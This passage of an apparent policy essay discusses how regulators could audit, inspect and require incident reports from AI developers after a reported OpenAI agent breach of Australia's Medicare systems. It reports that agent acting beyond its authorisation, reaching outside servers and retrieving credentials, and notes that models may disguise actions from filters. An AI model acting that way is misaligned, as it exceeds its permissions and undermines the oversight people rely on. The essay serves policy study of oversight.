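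Auditing more often would not be enough if each audit still took months. If a full audit of Larkfield took 14 weeks and the company released a new model every seven weeks, two audits would always be under way, and each would finish just as the company released the second model after the one audited.

Reassessing after major releases and serious incidents, as Brundage and colleagues propose, is more practical. A regulator could add other triggers, such as a weakened safeguard or a new ability to act on outside computers. Developers would have to declare each trigger, and auditors would examine only what had changed. If the review took three weeks, Larkfield's customers would have four weeks with both a current model and a current report.

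The weakness of this plan is that changes interact. A filter may have worked well on the old model because that model was bad at disguising its actions. Testing only the new parts would not show whether the filter still works, and testing everything would take 14 weeks again. A company also has a reason to describe a large change as several small ones. The regulator could redo some of the shorter checks as full tests to learn how often the shorter versions miss something, but that would require auditors, who are scarce.

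Committees don't need to keep up with every model release. The Australian inquiry's questions about who inside OpenAI knew of the breach, and why nobody told Altman, will be just as useful after three more models are released.

### Training and internal use

OpenAI's agent reached Medicare during training and evaluation, when it lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. A rule that applies only from release would not have covered this incident. Albanese wants the planned regulator to oversee security throughout development, which would include training and evaluation.

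Before a company uses a model internally, the most useful check may be an inspection of the environment where the model works. Auditors can't fully test a model that changes every day in training, but they can find out whether it can send commands to outside servers, whether someone is alerted when it tries, and whether the logs survive. OpenAI's agent needed public statistics, and a stored copy of the relevant websites might have supplied them without a live connection. Researchers would object that some skills require the real internet, and that waiting for an inspector would slow their work. A regulator could approve a type of training environment once and inspect it again only when the company changed it.

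When such controls fail, outsiders depend on the developer to report what happened. The Australian review's third recommendation was that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a legal duty to report. Kwon said that without one, OpenAI had been trying to invent a standard while dealing with the breach.

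OpenAI published its own reporting framework on 16 September, along with six incidents that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. Some delay in publishing is sensible while a website still has the flaw, but security is a poor reason to delay telling the website's owner.

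If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, Services Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. The requirement would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

Kwon said OpenAI stayed silent because it wanted more facts first. Early reports can indeed be wrong. According to the email of 10 September, OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but in its published statement of 28 September it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Even so, Services Australia could have started repairs based on the first message, so a law should let companies report early and correct themselves later.

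A harder objection is that a reporting duty triggered by discovery rewards companies for not looking. A developer that never searched its old runs would have had nothing to report about Medicare. The review also suggested exploring a "failure to prevent" offence, under which a developer could face prosecution if its model did harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would give companies a reason to monitor their agents, but also a reason to keep quiet about what they found. Like the joint committee, the review aims to make companies less afraid to disclose. Its fourth recommendation suggests protections for developers "and others" who report incidents, including near misses.

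Employees could also report incidents. Some people at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for a month before Australia did. A protected disclosure law would let an engineer in that position tell the regulator in confidence, whatever her contract said, and would forbid the company from punishing her. She may know only part of the story, and she may reveal an unrepaired flaw or a trade secret. The law should therefore direct her to a regulator with secure systems before a newspaper, but it should still protect her. Even with that protection, she might not report, because she could reasonably assume that her managers were already doing so.

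### Developers in another country

Britain and Australia both depend on models that American companies develop. The Australian Federal Police told Parliament that they had not investigated the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that a Senate inquiry had called the heads of both companies to appear. The next day, The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026) reported that neither company would attend that week's hearing. Both companies sent people other than their CEOs to Sydney on 6 October.

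Australia has some bargaining power because both companies have agreed to be the main buyers of computing power from large data centres that still need official approval. The government could make cooperation with its regulator a condition of approval. But it also wants the investment, and conditions on data centres or sales apply only to companies that want to do business in the country. The agent could have reached the Medicare server from California even if OpenAI had never sold anything in Australia.

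An agreement between governments would fit the problem best. A regulator in the developer's home country would require the incident report and pass it to every affected government within, say, a day. Each government would name one office to receive these reports around the clock, instead of relying on a public inbox. The governments' AI institutes could also share test results. The agreement would suit developers too, since OpenAI says it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

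Foreign regulators depend on the developer's home country, which for most frontier developers is the United States. It has no general requirement for companies to report dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it, so American officials might have nothing to pass on. They may also be reluctant to help foreign regulators penalise an American company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia's rules for social media. An agreement limited to warnings would be easier to reach than one on penalties, and would have dealt with the 30 days of silence in the Medicare case.

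### Risks that arise between companies

Suppose that five developers each run a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and that five auditors correctly confirm that every company is within its limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. A minister who thought she had accepted a 1% risk for the country would have accepted nearly five times as much.

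Competition can also increase each company's risk. Suppose Larkfield plans six weeks of safety testing, but a rival releases its model after four. Larkfield's managers then cut their own testing to four weeks and amend their published framework to match. Audits would find that both companies had kept their promises. Larkfield's auditor could note that its promise had become weaker, but she has no right to examine the rival, whose release prompted the change. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allowed this kind of response, under certain conditions.

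Some effects come from the whole industry's progress. HeadTopics reports that Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said AI had cut the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its first use in an attack from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He gave little explanation for these figures. If they are even roughly right, a hospital that fixes software flaws once a month is in far more danger than before, and it would not learn this from an audit of any one developer.

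A regulator with access to every developer's audits could add up the risks, compare changes in testing time, and give the legislature a yearly report on the industry. Where companies were cutting back on the same precaution, the regulator could raise the minimum standard for all of them on the same day, so that none lost customers by being careful. Ministers would decide how much total risk to accept.

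Opponents can reasonably object that a common minimum might protect the largest companies from competition. Six weeks of testing costs OpenAI little compared with its revenue, but it might put a small newcomer out of business. If the developers instead agreed among themselves to slow down, the agreement could look much like a cartel. A public body should therefore set the minimum and consult newcomers as well as the leaders. It would also have to watch foreign competitors, because a national minimum would not bind a less careful company abroad, which would continue to put pressure on domestic developers.

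### Duplicated demands

Adding more bodies would not necessarily improve oversight. After Albanese's announcement, his department led a taskforce with five other public bodies, and the Signals Directorate helped with a separate forensic investigation. The government also sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The joint committee held its hearing at the same time, while US senators were still waiting for OpenAI's answers about Hugging Face.

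The next Congress will probably add to the list. Democrats take control of both houses, and the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running record of the technology inquiries its members have promised. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's tests and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, wants one of its first hearings to cover AI. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Republicans lose the majority, so a new chair may start over with many of his questions.

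Each request for information about an incident takes time from the engineers who understand it and may still be repairing its cause. If one regulator wants a report within 72 hours and another within five days, and they define an incident differently, company lawyers will spend the first hours comparing definitions. A standard incident form would help, as would one lead authority that collects the facts and shares them with everyone entitled to see them.

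Allowing only one inquiry would go too far. The Australian government accepted all 18 of its review's recommendations but did not publish the review itself, citing national security. Marles said the review showed that the country had "really good cybersecurity protections". Two weeks later, ministers had to give Parliament the emails that Senator Fatima Payman had requested, which showed that the warning had taken nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A lead authority can prevent duplicate fact-finding, but legislators should remain free to request the underlying documents.

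### When each body thinks another has checked

Suppose three bodies examine Larkfield's model and each has a 90% chance of noticing a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If the second and third only read the first one's report, the chance is one in ten, though the public still hears of three checks.

A check can be missed even when no one is lazy. The government's testers may examine a model and assume that the private auditors have confirmed it is the version on sale, while the auditors assume that the testers would have noticed a different version. A legislative committee may then read two favourable reports and move on, unaware that no one confirmed the version.

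Australia had a version of this problem before the breach. In August 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published a "stress test" of the country's laws, based on the views of 64 experts. Its lead author, Greg Sadler, said nobody disputed which regulators should deal with AI in medical devices or aircraft, but none was addressing the risks of general-purpose models, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). A chart in Journal of Cyber Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) shows that 80% of the experts thought government measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents were inadequate. The group was campaigning for new laws and may have attracted experts who agreed with it, but ten months later an agent did take unauthorised actions on a government website.

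Regulators could reduce misplaced reliance by keeping a list of what needs checking at each developer, such as internal models, training environments, the version on sale and incident reporting. For each item, they would record who last checked it, when, and whether that body examined the evidence itself or accepted another's word. Regulators might come to fill in the list without much thought, and a public copy would show attackers where to look, so a legislative committee might have to read the detailed version in private. But its members would not need to understand neural networks to notice that an item was unchecked and ask the head of the regulator who would check it.
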